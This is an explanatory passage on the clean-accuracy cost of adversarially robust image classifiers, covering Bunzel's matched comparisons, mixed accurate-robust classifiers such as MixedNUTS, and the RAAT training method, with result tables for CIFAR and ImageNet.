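### How large is the cost in practice?

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 186 robust networks in *VanillaBench* with that of ordinary models. The table gives the mean difference in percentage points. The first column of results compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, and the second includes only exact matches.

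| Benchmark | Matched architecture | Exact matches only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

These numbers come from the paper's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict. For example, according to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 network has clean accuracy below 64%, but the mean in the table is 87.49%.

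The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model includes both the accuracy lost to robustness and the effects of other differences, such as newer architectures and training on huge outside datasets. Matching models by architecture removes some of these differences, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are.

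Bunzel's matched comparison on CIFAR-100 probably overstates the accuracy lost to robustness. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel reports is 20.21 points below its approximate match, an ordinary network. That would put the match at 95.34%, the same figure Bunzel uses for it on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points.

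Other choices may understate the loss of accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel took some of the accuracies for ordinary networks from models trained with an older recipe. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group used additional data. One robust ImageNet network had slightly higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network it was matched with.

The averages also include networks from as early as 2018. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ group average 93.65% clean accuracy, while the ordinary networks matched to the whole group have a median accuracy of 96.00%. The corresponding figures are 74.87% and 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and 77.94% and 83.12% on ImageNet. This rough comparison suggests that the most robust networks now lose about two to six points, less than the averages in the table.

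### Combining an accurate and a robust classifier

Raising the weight β in TRADES increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, moving the network along a trade-off curve. A better method moves the curve itself, so that a network can have higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy.

Bai and colleagues try to move the curve by combining two networks, one trained for clean accuracy and one for robustness. Their mixed classifier computes

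p_i = (1 − α) · g_i + α · h_i

where g_i and h_i are the probabilities that the accurate and robust networks give to class i. The weight α is at least one half, so the robust network has at least as much influence as the accurate one.

Under attack, the accurate network can do no worse than give a wrong class a probability of 1. This reduces the correct class's lead by 1 − α. If the robust network still gives the correct class a lead of m, it contributes αm. The mixed prediction is therefore safe if

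m ≥ (1 − α) / α

throughout the allowed radius. With α = 0.8, the robust network needs a lead of 0.25. Mixing logits would not give this protection, because an attacker could make the accurate network's logits very large.

The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they misclassify a clean image. Suppose that, for a clean image of a cat, the robust network assigns 0.40 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat", while the accurate network assigns 1 to "cat". With α = 0.8, the combined scores are 0.40 for "cat" and 0.32 for "dog". Now suppose an attack on another cat image makes the accurate network assign 1 to "dog", but the robust network still assigns 0.60 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog". "Cat" still scores higher, by 0.48 to 0.36.

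Adaptive smoothing adds a third network that chooses α separately for each image, giving the robust network more weight when the image seems to have been attacked. Bai and colleagues proved that, if the allowed perturbations of different classes don't overlap, some way of choosing α makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. As with class separation, this doesn't show that training can find it.

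An attacker can also target the network that chooses α, so Bai and colleagues tested a version of AutoAttack that tries to lower α. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, they report 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy is ten points higher than that of the leading single network from 2023, and robust accuracy is about four points lower. Bai and colleagues found that the network choosing α resisted the kinds of attack it had trained on, but it remains unclear whether a different attack could fool it.

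### Mixing without further training

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, returned to a fixed α and changed how the two networks express confidence. They give the accurate network's chosen class a probability of 1, so an attack can't make its mistakes more confident than its correct answers. They then transform the robust network's logits to widen the difference between clear and hesitant predictions:

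1. Rescale the logits for each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant c and push low values towards zero.
3. Raise the size of each value to a power p, keep its sign, and multiply the result by s.

For example, suppose a clear prediction has top two values of 2.5 and 0.5 after step 2, and an uncertain one has 1.0 and 0.8. The gaps are 2.0 and 0.2, a ratio of 10. Cubing the values changes the gaps to about 15.5 and 0.49, a ratio of about 32.

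A search over 512 combinations sets the three constants. For each combination, it chooses α so that a required share of the robust network's correct predictions under attack keep a large enough lead. It then picks the combination that leaves the fewest wrong predictions with such a lead on clean images, because the accurate network can't correct those. The search takes seconds once the robust network's lead under attack has been measured on about 1,000 images.

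On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS reached 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust network, while its robust accuracy was only 0.87 points lower. It reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS improves the tradeoff curve between clean and robust accuracy, at least where clean accuracy is high. A simple alternative would be to send a random 2% of images to a network with 91% clean accuracy and no robustness, and the rest to the robust network. This would lose the same 0.87 points of robust accuracy as MixedNUTS but gain only about 0.3 points of clean accuracy. Changing α in MixedNUTS moves the classifier along the improved curve without retraining either network.

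MixedNUTS doesn't raise the highest robust accuracy, because it relies on the robust network to resist attacks. It also runs two networks for every image, and the accurate one can benefit from much larger training sets, so the improvement doesn't come from mixing alone. But a limit like the one proved by Tsipras and colleagues would apply to every classifier, however much data or compute it used. If the measured robustness is correct, earlier robust CIFAR-100 networks lost more clean accuracy than their robustness required.

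The measurement depends on attacks. Giving the accurate network's choice a probability of 1 removes that network's gradient, which could make AutoAttack less effective, so Bai and colleagues designed stronger attacks that address this problem. The condition on m provides another check, since an attacker must reduce the robust network's lead to succeed, and that network still has a usable gradient.

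### Reducing the cost during training

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, try to make a single network robust with less loss of accuracy. They looked at training images that the network classifies correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Reducing or removing the attack on these images during training hardly changed the network's final robustness but did affect its clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

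Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary. It also adds a penalty that makes predictions change more smoothly between inputs. For each training image, RAAT makes two altered copies, attacks both, and blends the results. The penalty pushes the prediction for this blend to match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked copies.

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three rows use ResNet-18 and the last two use PreActResNet-18. Cons-AT is an earlier method that encourages consistent predictions for two attacked copies of an image. RAAT# adds the new method to ReBAT, the earlier remedy for robust overfitting.

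| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| RAAT# | 82.76% | 51.65% |

RAAT improved both clean and robust accuracy over PGD training, and RAAT# improved both over ReBAT, so the method seems to improve the trade-off slightly. But RAAT's lead over Cons-AT is no larger than the variation between runs. The RAAT++ version mostly trades one kind of accuracy for the other. With ResNet-18, it had higher accuracy than RAAT under PGD, but its clean accuracy was four points lower and its accuracy under AutoAttack was also slightly lower. The paper's summary rows take the better of RAAT and RAAT++ separately for each measure, so they can combine gains that no single network achieved.

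Even RAAT's 83.69% clean accuracy is more than nine points below the 93.02% that Bunzel lists for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.
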